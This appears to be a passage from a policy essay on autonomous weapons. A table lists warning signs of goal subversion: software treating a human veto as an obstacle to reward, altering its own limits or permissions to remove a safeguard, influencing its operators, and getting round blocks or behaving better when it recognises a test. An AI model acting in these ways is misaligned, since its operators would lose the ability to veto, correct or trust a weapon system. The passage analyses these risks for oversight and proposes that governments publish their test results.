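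| Change in a weapon | Why it matters | Where it might be visible |
|---|---|---|
| The software plans its own series of actions instead of labelling pictures or following a route | It could find a path to an outcome nobody intended | Contracts and technical descriptions |
| Developers train it by rewarding mission results | Anything that lowers the score, including a veto, becomes an obstacle | Research papers and review documents |
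| It takes orders in ordinary language and sends messages to its crew | It can represent its operators and influence them | Manuals and public demonstrations |
| It can alter its own limits, permissions or software | It could remove a safeguard | Security audits |
| In tests, it gets round blocks or behaves better when it recognises a test | This is evidence of behaviour, not only of ability | Test results and incident reports |

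The last change should count for most. Reward training should also count heavily by itself, as the CoinRun agents showed.

Larger swarms, faster missiles and drones that fly without a radio link increase the damage a brittle weapon can do before anyone stops it. They do not give the weapon a new aim, so they should not raise the weight given to goal subversion.

Outsiders will see some of these changes late or not at all. A government that wants others to trust its weapons could publish at least the training method and the results of any test in which the software worked around a limit.
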